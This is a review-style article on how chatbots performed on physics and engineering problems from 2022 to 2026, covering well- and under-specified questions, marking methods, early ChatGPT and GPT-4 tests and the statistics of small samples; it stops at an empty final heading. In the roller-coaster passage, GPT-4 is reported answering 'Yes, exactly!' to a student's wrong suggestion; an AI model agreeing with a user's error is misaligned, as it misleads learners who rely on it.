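# How well chatbots solve physics and engineering problems: well-specified and open-ended questions, 2022 to 2026

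## The kinds of question and how answers are marked

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that uses a large language model to answer typed questions. Physics teachers and education researchers soon started giving it homework, examination papers and standard tests, and marking its answers. In the best-known of these studies, *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving* (2023), Wang, Burkholder and colleagues gave ChatGPT forty problems from a college course in engineering physics. It solved most of the problems that supplied every number needed, but hardly any of those that left some out. Researchers have since given similar questions to much newer models. Comparing results takes some care because the studies use different terms for their questions and mark answers differently.

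### From question to answer

A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*. The program works out a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and the text it has written so far. It then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training on an enormous amount of writing. The program produces "sin 30° = 0.5" in the same way as the rest of the sentence, without a calculator, although some later systems can pass arithmetic to separate software.

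Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the program nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high one it picks less likely tokens more often. A wrong formula or sign early on can make everything after it wrong, since the basic loop never revises a token.

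Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, is a low-effort way to try to get better answers from a model. The user asks the model to write out its working before it answers, so that the final answer is based on the written steps as well as the question. Wang and colleagues just added "step-by-step" to their instruction. Tschisgale and colleagues told the model to state its assumptions, pick out the relevant physics, solve the problem and then check whether the result was plausible.

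Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, after training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Unlike the first ChatGPT, which began its reply immediately, a reasoning model first produces intermediate text in which it can try different approaches. OpenAI advises giving these models plain instructions, because prompting them to work step by step may make their answers worse.

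The line between the two types of model has since blurred. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a marking procedure) of engineering calculations. Its 2026 version includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which does no such preliminary working unless the user switches it on. Switching it on raised the score by 4.6 percentage points, to 99.7%. A model's score is therefore of little use unless the setting is reported with it.

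### Context and data

Wang and colleagues place each problem on two scales, context and data. Context runs from abstract settings, with frictionless planes and massless pulleys, to situations that people meet at home or at work. On the data scale, a well-specified problem supplies everything the solver needs, while an under-specified one leaves some data for the solver to look up, estimate or assume. The two scales are independent, so a problem about a real building can still supply every number. All forty of their problems have real-world settings, so their comparison is only about data. GPT-4's good results on school examinations such as AP Physics 2 came mostly from problems with abstract settings and complete data.

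The log cabin problem is a good example of a well-specified question. The task is to find how strong a rope a builder needs to winch logs up a hill, given that the heaviest log weighs 500 lb, the coefficient of friction between log and hill is 0.8, and the hill slopes at 30 degrees.

Suppose the rope runs parallel to the slope and the winch moves the log at a steady speed, so that the forces along the slope balance. Gravity pulls the log downhill with 500 × sin 30° = 250 lb. The log presses into the hill with 500 × cos 30° ≈ 433 lb, and friction comes to 0.8 of that, about 346 lb. Friction also acts downhill, because the log is moving up. The rope has to overcome both:

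T = W(sin θ + μ cos θ) = 500 × (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.866) ≈ 596 lb

This is more than the log weighs because the rope must also overcome friction. A rope that could hold only 596 lb would snap if the winch jerked, but the problem does not require a safety margin. Even here, the solver must assume that the log moves at a steady speed and that the rope is parallel to the surface. Problems can be more or less well-specified, which is presumably why Wang and colleagues use a scale.

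The dresser problem is at the other end of the range. Some IKEA dressers have tipped over when children climbed them by pulling on the drawers, and the company supplies a mount that fixes the top of the dresser to the wall. The task is to find how strong the mount must be, with an equation showing how the answer depends on the child's weight and on the dresser's size and weight. The problem statement contains no numbers. The solver could look up the dresser's dimensions in a catalogue, but still has to decide how heavy the child is, how far out the child hangs and which edge the dresser tips around. A marker can still tell a right answer from a wrong one, because the equation must relate the forces and distances in a particular way, whatever numbers the solver chooses.

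### Missing data, unclear goals and competing aims

Under-specified problems differ from ill-defined ones, though the two are easily confused. A problem is well-defined if the starting point, the goal and the permitted steps are all clear. The standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another under fixed rules. Wang and colleagues keep the distinction between well-defined and ill-defined problems separate from their own. The dresser problem lacks data, but its goal is clear. "Make this bedroom safer for a toddler" would be ill-defined even if every piece of furniture had been measured and weighed, because nobody has said what would count as finished.

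Other researchers draw this distinction less strictly. Tschisgale and colleagues call Olympiad problems well-defined partly because the statement contains all the necessary information, and they describe the forty problems as a mixture of well-defined and ill-defined ones. In practice the two properties often occur together, so blurring them does little harm in a literature review. The distinction matters more when someone wants to know why a model failed, because supplying the density of concrete helps a solver who lacked that number but not one who was never told what to find.

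Open-ended problems have no single correct answer. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems at three levels, illustrates this with a drone. At the lowest level, the solver calculates the energy the drone uses when it runs at 200 watts for 30 minutes, which is 360,000 joules. At the next level, the drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h, using 20% more than its normal 180 watts on the uphill first half, and the solver works out whether an 8,000 mAh, 11.1-volt battery will last. It will, because the trip takes about 40 watt-hours and the battery holds about 89. At the top level, the solver designs a drone system for urban delivery that balances range, payload and cost.

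No amount of extra data would reduce the last task to a calculation. A bigger battery increases the drone's range but reduces its payload, so two competent teams could submit different designs and both deserve good marks. Zhou and colleagues describe this level as both under-specified and open-ended. Their example is both, whereas the dresser problem is only under-specified.

Missing information can also be a mistake by the question writer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions in six benchmarks whose problems are all supposed to have one definite answer. They count a missing assumption as a defect if the solver needs it to reach the intended answer and cannot infer it from the text. Wang and colleagues leave data out on purpose to see how the solver responds. The same omission can be a fair test in one study and a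 flaw in the other, depending on whether the marker accepts any reasonable assumption or only the one the question writer intended.

### Ways of marking

The simplest method is to compare the final answer with a reference answer and ignore the working. Wang and colleagues scored their forty problems this way and went through the working only when the answer was wrong. This method is quick, and for numerical problems the main decision is how much rounding to allow.

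Marking only the final answer misses errors in the working. *Multi-Physics* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese physics problems, describes a case in which the model Claude 4 Sonnet wrongly assumed that two bodies had accelerations of equal size, got the direction of a force wrong, and still reached the correct answer. Gull and colleagues looked for similar errors on a larger scale, using a program that rechecks each calculation a model displays. In the worst case, it flagged a slip in 23.2% of a model's correct answers, though this figure is less alarming than it may seem because it includes bad rounding in the last digit as well as serious errors. Final-answer marking also gives no credit for correct steps in a wrong answer, which seems to me more unfair to the solver. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained roughly half of the correct intermediate quantities.

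A rubric gives marks for parts of a solution. Tschisgale and colleagues used the official marking schemes of the German Physics Olympiad, which reward a sound picture of the situation and the right choice of physics as well as the result. Applying a rubric takes human judgement. When two raters independently marked the same 60 solutions, their marks differed on average by between 4.5% and 15.2% of full marks, depending on the problem, before they discussed the differences. A marking scheme can also leave out a good method that its writer did not think of. For open-ended design tasks, there are few alternatives to a rubric. Zhou and colleagues give marks on such tasks for extracting the relevant information, applying engineering knowledge, weighing competing aims and allowing for uncertainty.

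Neither method is practical by hand for tens of thousands of answers, so many benchmarks use a rule-based program, which extracts the final answer from the text and applies hand-written rules to decide whether it equals the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs of this type on mathematics. When a program accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the programs also rejected about 14% of correct answers, because the same answer can be written in many ways. Such a program may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

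Rule-based marking programs probably reject correct answers more often in physics and engineering, because answers there come with units and conventions. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that replacing the rules with a trained model helps particularly in these fields. Huang and colleagues also found that the programs rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so this kind of marking can hide some of the progress it is meant to measure.

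The remaining option is to have another language model mark the answers. This can work very well for short answers with a reliable reference. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a marker built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that performed almost identically to human markers on competition mathematics. But model markers also make mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example of OpenAI's o3 accepting a set of solutions that was only partly correct. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that models marking against a rubric sometimes treat fragments of evidence as meeting a criterion in full, and sometimes impose requirements that the rubric does not contain.

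*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful test of model marking in physics. The researchers had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions and averaged the marks. Without a reference answer, the average mark was off by 12.7% of the marks available. With the correct solution, the error fell to 8.3%, compared with 5.1% for individual human markers. When the researchers supplied deliberately false solutions, with a flipped sign or a number ten times too large, the error rose to 31.6%, so the models were relying more on the reference than on the physics. The models' ranking of essays bore almost no relation to the human ranking, but the human markers hardly agreed with one another either, so it is hard to say which ranking was wrong.

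That result with false solutions matters because reference answers do contain mistakes. Ansari and colleagues therefore sort apparent failures into three groups. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question. A grader error is a correct answer that the marker rejects. A benchmark error is a fault in the question or in the reference answer. A percentage score alone does not distinguish between them. Some benchmarks now combine marking methods to reduce these errors. EngTrace uses a program for most checks and a model for the rest, while on EngiBench's open-ended tasks people review the marks that models give.

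### One attempt or several

Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT each problem only once under each instruction, which they list as a limitation of their study. Tschisgale and colleagues cite an experiment by Kieser and Wulff in which ChatGPT with GPT-4 solved the same mechanics problem in 5 of 10 attempts. A single attempt would have recorded either a success or a failure, and either result would have been misleading. Totals also vary by chance. If a model solves each of twenty problems half the time, one pass through them gives ten right answers on average, but eight or twelve would be unremarkable, so small differences between two models on a short list may well be luck.

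Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, ran OpenAI's o3-mini five times on each textbook problem and counted a problem as solved only if all five answers were right. One problem counted as unsolved shows how ambiguous wording can make the answers vary. A gas starts at a stated gauge pressure (pressure above atmospheric) and expands to 101.3 kPa, but it is unclear whether the second figure is also a gauge pressure. In four runs the model treated it as the actual pressure and got 5.6 kJ, the textbook's answer. In the fifth it treated it as a gauge pressure and got 1.8 J. Bralin and Rebello concede that the question may be at fault.

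Researchers also report results from repeated attempts as mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts, and pass@4, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in four attempts. The two can differ greatly. If a model solves a problem half the time and its attempts are independent, the expected mean@4 is 50% and the expected pass@4 is 94%, while the chance of five right answers in a row is 3%. Pass@4 is a fair measure of what a model can reach, but a student with no answer key does not know which of four conflicting answers is right. Mean@4 is closer to the accuracy that student gets by asking once.

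Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not show whether it can solve the problem with different numbers. Gull and colleagues generated fifteen versions of each of their 150 problems, changing the quantities and sometimes the equation that applies. All eleven models they tested solved at least one version of at least 145 problems, but the share of problems that a model solved in every version ranged from 31% to 90%.

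## The first tests on physics questions, 2022 to 2023

The first people to test ChatGPT on physics were mostly teachers, who used questions they already had, such as homework sets, old exams and a standard concept test. The original ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. In mid-March 2023 OpenAI gave paying users a much stronger model, GPT-4, so results from early 2023 can differ a lot depending on the month.

### Could ChatGPT pass a physics course?

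Kortemeyer (2023), in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, tested the 9 January release of ChatGPT on a first-year course that he used to teach at Michigan State University. The calculus-based course covers mechanics, some thermodynamics, electricity and magnetism, and a little modern physics. He marked the answers as he would a student's. ChatGPT could read only text, so he described the diagrams in words, as a teacher would for a blind student. He concedes that this changes the character of a question.

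He started with the Force Concept Inventory, a test of thirty multiple-choice questions on force and motion that needs very little calculation. Each question has five options, and the wrong ones reflect ideas that beginners often hold, such as that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. ChatGPT got 18 right (60%), where guessing would give about six. A score of 60% is usually taken to mean that a student has only just begun to use Newton's ideas coherently. The course used the inventory only to measure how much students had learned, and based the grade on four other components.

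| Component | How Kortemeyer scored it | Score | Share of grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework (76 problems) | Full credit for a right answer, usually within five attempts, with hints in between | 55% | 20% |
| Clicker questions (12, from one lecture) | 100% for a right answer, 60% for a wrong one | 93% | 5% |
| Programming exercises | The course's usual criteria, with feedback allowed and a bonus task | 120% | 5% |
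| Exam (30 questions) | First answer only, no help | 47% | 70% |

The weighted total is 54.55%, which earned a grade of 1.5 on a scale that runs up to 4.0. That is a narrow pass, enough for course credit but below the 2.0 average a student needs to graduate. The coursework raised the grade, which would have been 1.0 on the exam alone. The clicker score is also inflated, since a student who got every question wrong would still have received 60%.

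Kortemeyer gave ChatGPT hints on the homework problems like those a classmate or teaching assistant would give. ChatGPT seldom recovered once it had made a mistake, even though the hints were always correct. Many of the mistakes were in arithmetic, and he found calculation errors in 25 of the 51 numerical homework problems. In one, ChatGPT calculated the angle whose tangent is 0.45/0.71 as 18.43 degrees, when it is about 32.4.

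Kortemeyer quotes part of an argument he had with ChatGPT about the final volume of an expanding gas. ChatGPT had found the right formula, 65 m³ × (120/40)^(3/5), which comes to about 126 m³, but it gave the result as 82.14 m³. When he pointed out that only the arithmetic was wrong, ChatGPT apologised, changed the exponent and gave 112.89. When he told it to leave the exponent alone, it gave 191.17. It then gave 195 twice, using a different wrong formula each time.

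ChatGPT's homework scores ranged from 68% in thermodynamics to 36% in special relativity. Kortemeyer attributes this range more to the mathematics than to the physics, since ChatGPT had particular trouble with square roots. He estimated that reliable arithmetic would have raised the total to 60% and the grade to 2.0.

ChatGPT did much better at programming. Although it could not reliably calculate 3 to the power 0.6 itself, it could write a program to do much harder calculations. One exercise was to simulate a negative charge that shoots between two fixed positive charges, slows down and comes back. ChatGPT's first program applied the force in the wrong direction and moved the charge twice in every time step. It fixed both errors after a single comment from Kortemeyer, then added a graph for the bonus marks, which made its work better than that of any of his students.

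Kortemeyer also estimated what score a teacher marking the exam by hand would have given. Five wrong answers were wrong only because of numerical slips and deserved substantial partial credit, while five right answers rested on faulty reasoning and deserved less than full marks. The two effects roughly cancel, and he put the hand-marked score at between 46% and 50%. They cancel partly by luck, since a different exam could easily have had more errors of one kind than the other.

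Kortemeyer calls the method "arguably anecdotal". He generally used the first conversation for each question, so the score could depend on how that conversation happened to go. For example, ChatGPT solved a thermodynamics problem on the exam, where it had one attempt, but failed the homework version, which had different numbers, despite several attempts and help.

### The Force Concept Inventory on GPT-4

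Colin West, a physicist at the University of Colorado, was running a similar test at the same time without knowing of Kortemeyer's. West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, used 23 of the inventory's 30 questions. He left out the other seven because describing their diagrams in words would have changed the task too much. GPT-3.5 answered 15 of the 23 correctly, and GPT-4 answered 22.

West (2023) put the seven questions back in a follow-up a few weeks later, *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, so that he could compare his results with Kortemeyer's. GPT-3.5 again got 15 right, this time out of 30, and GPT-4 got 28. GPT-3.5 would have ranked at the 39th percentile among West's students at the end of a first physics course, and GPT-4 above the 96th.

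Kortemeyer's score of 18 out of 30 for GPT-3.5 is compatible with West's 15. They used different releases and described the diagrams in different words, and a gap of three questions could also be due to chance. The rise from 15 to 28 is too large to explain that way.

West also read the explanations, which are more informative than the scores. In one question, someone swings a steel ball in a circle on a string, and the string breaks. The original question shows the possible paths in a drawing. West used compass directions instead and said that the ball was moving north when the string broke. He avoided describing the right path as "tangential to the circle", since a language model might pick that phrase just because it often appears near "circular motion". GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that the ball would continue along the tangent, but then said that this meant east and that gravity would bend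 the path to the west. GPT-4 correctly answered that the ball would keep going north in a straight line.

West judged ten of GPT-3.5's explanations fully correct. Five more came with a right answer but contained a false statement, such as that a rocket with a constant sideways thrust moves in a circle. The other fifteen were badly wrong. He judged 26 of GPT-4's explanations fully correct and three nearly correct.

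The remaining explanation was for a question that GPT-3.5 had also failed in Kortemeyer's test. The question gives the positions of two sliding blocks every 0.2 seconds and asks whether they ever have the same speed. One block moves at a steady 2 metres per second while the other speeds up from about 1 to 3.5, so their speeds must match when the second block reaches 2. GPT-3.5 made an arithmetic slip and concluded that the speeds never match, which does not follow even from its own wrong numbers. GPT-4 got all the numbers right but still drew a wrong conclusion.

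GPT-4's other wrong answer is more understandable. The question is about a box that someone pushes across a floor against friction, and GPT-4 chose the option that would be correct if air resistance mattered. It answered correctly when West added that air resistance was negligible, which a student would normally assume without being told.

Kortemeyer and West disagree about what GPT-3.5's mistakes were like. Kortemeyer saw a beginner's misconceptions, such as the belief that a pushed object immediately moves in the direction of the push, regardless of its earlier motion. West found that most of the wrong explanations were random or self-contradictory, whereas a student's usually have some internal logic. They probably disagree because Kortemeyer relied mostly on which options ChatGPT chose. The inventory's wrong options come from student misconceptions, so almost any wrong choice will look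 like one. West's findings are better evidence of what the mistakes were like because they come from reading the explanations.

To see how stable the answers were, West asked ChatGPT to regenerate them up to ten times. About a third of GPT-3.5's answers changed noticeably. GPT-4's hardly changed, and its two wrong answers were as stable as the right ones, so asking GPT-4 again would not have exposed its mistakes. Changing irrelevant details in a question, such as replacing a boy with a steel ball by a girl with a rock, made little difference to either model's correct answers.

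GPT-4 had more trouble with questions in everyday wording. In one, West described racing toys off a dining table with his toddler. The big truck West pushed landed further away than the small car his son pushed, and West asked whether that was because the truck was bulkier. GPT-4 largely agreed, saying that the heavier truck has more momentum and so travels further. But both toys fall from the same height and spend the same time in the air, so the distance depends on how fast they leave the table. The obvious explanation is that West pushed harder. He tried only three questions of this sort, and he notes that other people got more sensible answers with different wording.

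OpenAI tested both models on AP Physics 2, an American exam that high-school students can take for college credit, graded from 1 to 5. West reports that GPT-4 got a 4, which put it between the 66th and 84th percentiles of test-takers, and GPT-3.5 got a 3, between the 30th and 66th. The percentiles are ranges because many students share each grade. With only five grades, the exam gives a less precise measure of the improvement than the inventory's thirty questions do.

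### Conversations about single questions

In one of the earliest tests, Gregorcic and Pendrill (2023) used a single question. In *ChatGPT and the frustrated Socrates*, they asked ChatGPT for the acceleration of a teddy bear at the highest point of a throw. The acceleration is 9.8 m/s² downwards throughout the flight, because gravity never stops acting. Many students conclude that it is zero at the highest point because the bear's velocity is zero there.

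ChatGPT's first reply gave the right number but then contradicted it by adding that no net force acts on the bear at the top. It also stated that the bear starts to accelerate downwards only after the highest point. Gregorcic and Pendrill tried to correct these errors with leading questions, as a teacher might, but had little success. They concluded that ChatGPT was not yet good enough to tutor students or to help them cheat. However, it regularly produced wrong answers that trainee teachers could use to practise marking.

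dos Santos (2023), in *Enhancing Physics Learning with ChatGPT, Bing Chat, and Bard as Agents-to-Think-With*, put the same question to newer chatbots in May 2023. GPT-4 answered correctly and explained why people often get it wrong. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which also ran on GPT-4, was right too. Google's Bard gave zero. Final-answer marking would have given the old GPT-3.5 reply full marks as well, so on this question the improvement was entirely in the explanation. (dos Santos's commentary misreports the GPT-3.5 answer as zero, but the reply he quotes has the correct figure.)

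A second question asked how fast a ball thrown upwards at 20 m/s is moving at half its maximum height. The options were 0, 10, 20 and 30 m/s, all of them wrong. At that height the ball has lost half its kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed, so it is moving at 20/√2, or about 14.1 m/s. GPT-3.5, Bing Chat and Bard all chose 10 m/s, each through different faulty reasoning. GPT-4 calculated 14.14 m/s and suggested that the question might contain a mistake.

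dos Santos rates GPT-4 the best of the chatbots and describes its answers as accurate, but a longer conversation about a roller-coaster loop contains a serious error. At the top of a loop, gravity and the push of the track both point down, towards the centre. The faster the cart goes, the more inward force it needs to stay on the circle, so the track has to push harder. GPT-4 told the supposed student the reverse, that the track needs to push when the cart is moving slowly. It had also just replied "Yes, exactly!" to the wrong suggestion of an upward force. A student could easily have come away more confused than before, even though GPT-4 handled the other two questions perfectly.

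### Small sets of worked problems

Tschisgale and colleagues summarise a few studies that gave ChatGPT textbook-style calculations. In a study by Liang and colleagues, ChatGPT solved 16 of 20 simple mechanics problems, with occasional calculation errors. The summary calls the model ChatGPT-3, but it was presumably GPT-3.5. López-Simó and Rezende found that GPT-3.5 solved 7 of 10 single-step problems but consistently failed on multi-step problems because of arithmetic errors and misapplied physics.

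Those two results from López-Simó and Rezende are more compatible than they may seem. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get three steps in a row right only 34% of the time, and five steps 17% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows why a decent score on short problems is a poor predictor of performance on longer ones.

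In Kieser and Wulff's test, mentioned earlier, GPT-4 solved the same mechanics problem, about a small mass sliding down a circular track, in 5 of 10 attempts. Kieser and Wulff compared ChatGPT's solutions with a standard account of how people solve physics problems, in which they picture the situation, choose an approach, carry it out and check the result. ChatGPT's solutions contained the first three stages but always left out the check. According to Bralin and Rebello, Kieser and Wulff noted that a user could get the check by asking ChatGPT whether its solution was plausible and why. That would help with an absurd answer, such as a car that weighs three grams, but probably less with an error like the gas volume in Kortemeyer's test, where 112.89 m³ looks no less plausible than 126.

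### What the early tests left out

Nearly all of these questions supplied the data needed to answer them. The inventory's questions left out only an occasional convention, such as the one about air resistance. The homework, exam and textbook problems included the necessary numbers.

One small exception was a conversation that Kortemeyer uses as an introduction. He told ChatGPT that a car had driven at 55 miles per hour for 7 hours and asked how far it was from where it started. ChatGPT answered 385 miles, which assumes a straight road. It didn't mention that the answer depends on the route until he asked what would happen if the car had not gone straight. One exchange about an easy case proves little, but it was an early sign of trouble with missing information. Wang and colleagues noticed that almost nobody had tested this, and most of their forty problems leave out some of the data.

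The samples were also small. If Liang and colleagues had picked their 20 problems at random from a larger set, a score of 16 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. For 7 out of 10, the range is about 35% to 93%. But researchers chose the problems because they were simple or familiar, so the uncertainty about physics problems in general is even larger. Collections with hundreds of problems soon followed.

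Many of the questions, or very similar ones, were already on the internet. Kortemeyer remarked that practically every physics homework problem ever set is online with a solution. His point was that students hardly needed ChatGPT to cheat, but ChatGPT may also have trained on those solutions.

### Could the models have memorised the test?

Whether a model trained on the test questions matters most for the Force Concept Inventory, because the test is famous and GPT-4's near-perfect score on it is the most impressive of the early results. A model that had trained on the questions and answers could score well without being able to solve new problems.

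West thought this unlikely. The inventory's publishers try to keep the answers private, and the copies he found online were mostly behind passwords or paywalls. Many were scanned images, which programs that collect text would miss, and the solutions were often in a different place from the questions. West also checked Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied much of ChatGPT's training text, and found that it had not indexed the sites he knew of that might hold solutions. This is reasonable evidence, but it covers only the sites he checked, and OpenAI has not published a full list of the models' training data.

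Kortemeyer tested the idea more directly, but with only one question. He changed the scenario of the inventory's last question and reordered the options, and ChatGPT still answered correctly. Reordering the options was a good precaution, because a model that had memorised only the letter of the right answer would then fail.

GPT-3.5's scores are some evidence against simple memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answer key should have got far more than 15 or 18 questions right. GPT-4 got 28, so its explanations are more useful evidence than its score. It correctly explained why a ball flies north in a version of the question that West had written himself, and an answer key would not contain that explanation. Its mistake about air resistance also looks more like the result of working through the question than of recalling the answer. Some of the questions, and explanations of them,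 may still have appeared many times in its training data.

A milder kind of memorisation is harder to object to. Textbooks and forums contain many explanations of why a truck and a car push on each other equally hard in a collision. Training on thousands of them is much like the way a student prepares, and the model may well be able to answer new questions about collisions as a result. The inventory cannot measure how far that ability extends. It was designed for students, who have seen far fewer worked examples, so a score that shows understanding in a student may show something narrower in a model.

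The cleanest way to rule out memorisation is to use questions that no model can have seen. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues did this in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), with 21 questions on relative motion that had never been online. They ran each question 30 times on three models from late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 73% with its preliminary reasoning switched off and about 85% with it on. First-year physics students averaged 62% after being taught the material. Most of the models' errors came from misreading the pictures. The results show that later models can do well on conceptual questions they have not memorised. They don't show what GPT-4 had memorised in 2023, but they make memorisation a less convincing explanation for high scores in general.

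A chatbot's score on a single question can depend heavily on the wording, so it is easy to read too much into one item. The first English translation of one of the 21 questions described a reference frame as "comoving" with an object, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning answered correctly once in 30 attempts. When Tufino and colleagues changed the word to "attached", it answered correctly 80% of the time.

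## The 2023 comparison of problems with and without full data

Wang and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT solves problems that leave out some of the data. Karen Wang, Carl Wieman, Shima Salehi and Nick Haber worked at Stanford University, and Eric Burkholder, who wrote the problems, taught physics at Auburn University. They posted a first version of the paper in October 2023, and the journal *Frontiers in Education* published it in January 2024.

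People mostly cite the study for finding that ChatGPT solved 62.5% of the problems with full data and 8.3% of those without. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it is much less clear that the missing data caused it.

### The forty problems

The problems were homework from Burkholder's introductory calculus-based physics course, taken mainly by engineering, chemistry and physics students. The course covers balanced forces and torques, momentum, energy, rotation, oscillations, waves and fluids. Wang and colleagues used only the problems about real situations that Burkholder had written himself, leaving out textbook exercises and questions where students had to explain a physical phenomenon. In one of the problems used, students work out how long an elevator takes to reach the top of the Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. In another, they determine which fishing line is strong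 enough to hang sculptures from the ceiling of an atrium.

Sixteen of the problems were well-specified and 24 were under-specified. The under-specified problems vary widely in how much data they give. The dresser problem gives no numbers, while a problem about the foundations of a skyscraper gives nearly all the data but omits the density of concrete. Wang and colleagues describe the amount of data as a scale, but their results divide the problems into two groups, so a problem that lacks one number counts the same as a problem that lacks all of them.

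*An equitable and effective approach to introductory mechanics* (Burkholder, Salehi and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier course that used the same approach with 96 students. Every problem had to have an answer that someone other than a physics teacher would care about. A typical textbook question gives a car's speed, its distance from a red light and the driver's reaction time, and asks for the braking acceleration. The course instead asked how stiff a spring a pinball machine needs to launch a ball to the top of the game. The student has to decide what matters, find the data and justify the assumptions. Such problems are hard in several ways at once, which is good for teaching but makes it difficult to tell why a solver failed.

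### Asking and marking

Wang and colleagues pasted each problem into the ChatGPT website, with GPT-4 selected, between May and August 2023. They chose the website over OpenAI's interface for programmers because students and teachers were more likely to use it. The only initial instruction was "solve the following physics problem". If ChatGPT replied that it needed more information, they told it to make reasonable assumptions. This happened on only two of the 24 under-specified problems, and ChatGPT usually filled in the missing data itself.

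Wang marked ChatGPT's answers in close collaboration with Wieman, a physicist, using solutions by the course's lead instructor as the standard. These solutions typically contain a diagram or list of key features, the relevant physics, the information needed and where to get it, and the calculation. ChatGPT did not have to follow that layout. When its answer was wrong, Wang compared its working with the instructor's step by step and recorded the main reason for the failure.

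When a problem is under-specified, the marker must also judge whether the solver's assumptions were reasonable. For instance, Wang and colleagues rejected a friction coefficient of 1 between a coffee cup and a car roof but accepted 0.6. They do not say how far an assumed value could be from the instructor's before they counted the answer as wrong. A more lenient marker might have raised the score on the 24 under-specified problems, but would hardly have changed the score on the other 16.

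### How certain is the gap?

ChatGPT solved 10 of the 16 well-specified problems and 2 of the 24 under-specified ones. Counting one of the ten as solved is slightly generous, because ChatGPT converted horsepower to kilowatts correctly but used an outside definition of horsepower instead of the figures in the problem.

Wang and colleagues compared the two groups with Fisher's exact test and report a p-value below 0.001. If the twelve successes were distributed at random among the forty problems, about five would fall among the sixteen well-specified ones on average. Ten or more would fall there only about once in 2,400 tries, a p-value of roughly 0.0004. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that methods based on Fisher's test are overly conservative with small samples. The evidence against chance is therefore, if anything, a little stronger than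 this p-value suggests.

The individual percentages are much less certain. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, and the usual formula for a 95% interval works badly here:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed success rate and n is the number of problems. For 2 out of 24, the formula gives a range from −3% to 19%, and a negative success rate is impossible. Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on simulated results where they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%:

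(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

GPT-4 solved 62.5% of the well-specified problems (95% interval 39% to 82%) and 8.3% of the under-specified ones (2% to 26%). The observed gap is 54 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 74 points. The study is therefore good evidence of a large gap, but the two percentages are imprecise measures of what GPT-4 could do.

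These intervals also assume that the problems are independent draws from a larger pool, but one teacher wrote all forty, and some are very similar. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring clusters of similar problems tends to make the intervals too narrow. The four problems on torque, the turning effect of a force, are an obvious cluster, and ChatGPT failed all of them. Counting those four as one failure would change the under-specified score from 2 out of 24 (8.3%) to 2 out of 21 (9.5%), so this cluster makes little difference.

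### Asking for the working step by step

In the second part of the study, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT all forty problems again with "step-by-step" added to the instruction. ChatGPT solved 11 of the 12 problems it had solved before and 3 of the 28 it had failed. A table in the appendix lists every problem, so readers can split the results by type.

| Problems | Solved with the plain instruction | Solved with "step-by-step" |
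|---|---|---|
| Well-specified (16) | 10 (62.5%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Under-specified (24) | 2 (8.3%) | 4 (16.7%) |
| All (40) | 12 (30%) | 14 (35%) |

The well-specified total stayed the same because ChatGPT solved one problem it had previously missed but missed one it had previously solved. The under-specified total rose only from two to four. The gap between the groups was still large, and Fisher's test on the new figures gives a p-value of about 0.006.

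Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as moderate but not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.81. Their test treats the two rounds as if they used separate sets of forty problems. Because both rounds used the same problems, it is better to look only at the four results that changed, of which three improved and one worsened. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 63% of the time. Even four improvements out of four would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. With so few changes, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

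We also can't tell how much of the change came from the new instruction, because Wang and colleagues did not run the original one a second time. The three gains and one loss could be the result of simply asking again.

One of the three gains, on the coffee cup problem, also involved extra help. This time ChatGPT stopped and said it needed the friction coefficient, and the researchers asked it to make reasonable assumptions about it. In the first round ChatGPT had used a poor value without stopping, so it never got that reply. The step-by-step instruction may have contributed to the gain by making ChatGPT stop, but the researchers also told it which number to think about.

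The instruction did not help with calculation errors. ChatGPT still failed all six problems that it had failed before because of them. It failed only one problem that it had solved before, because of a trigonometry mistake.

### Did the missing data cause the gap?

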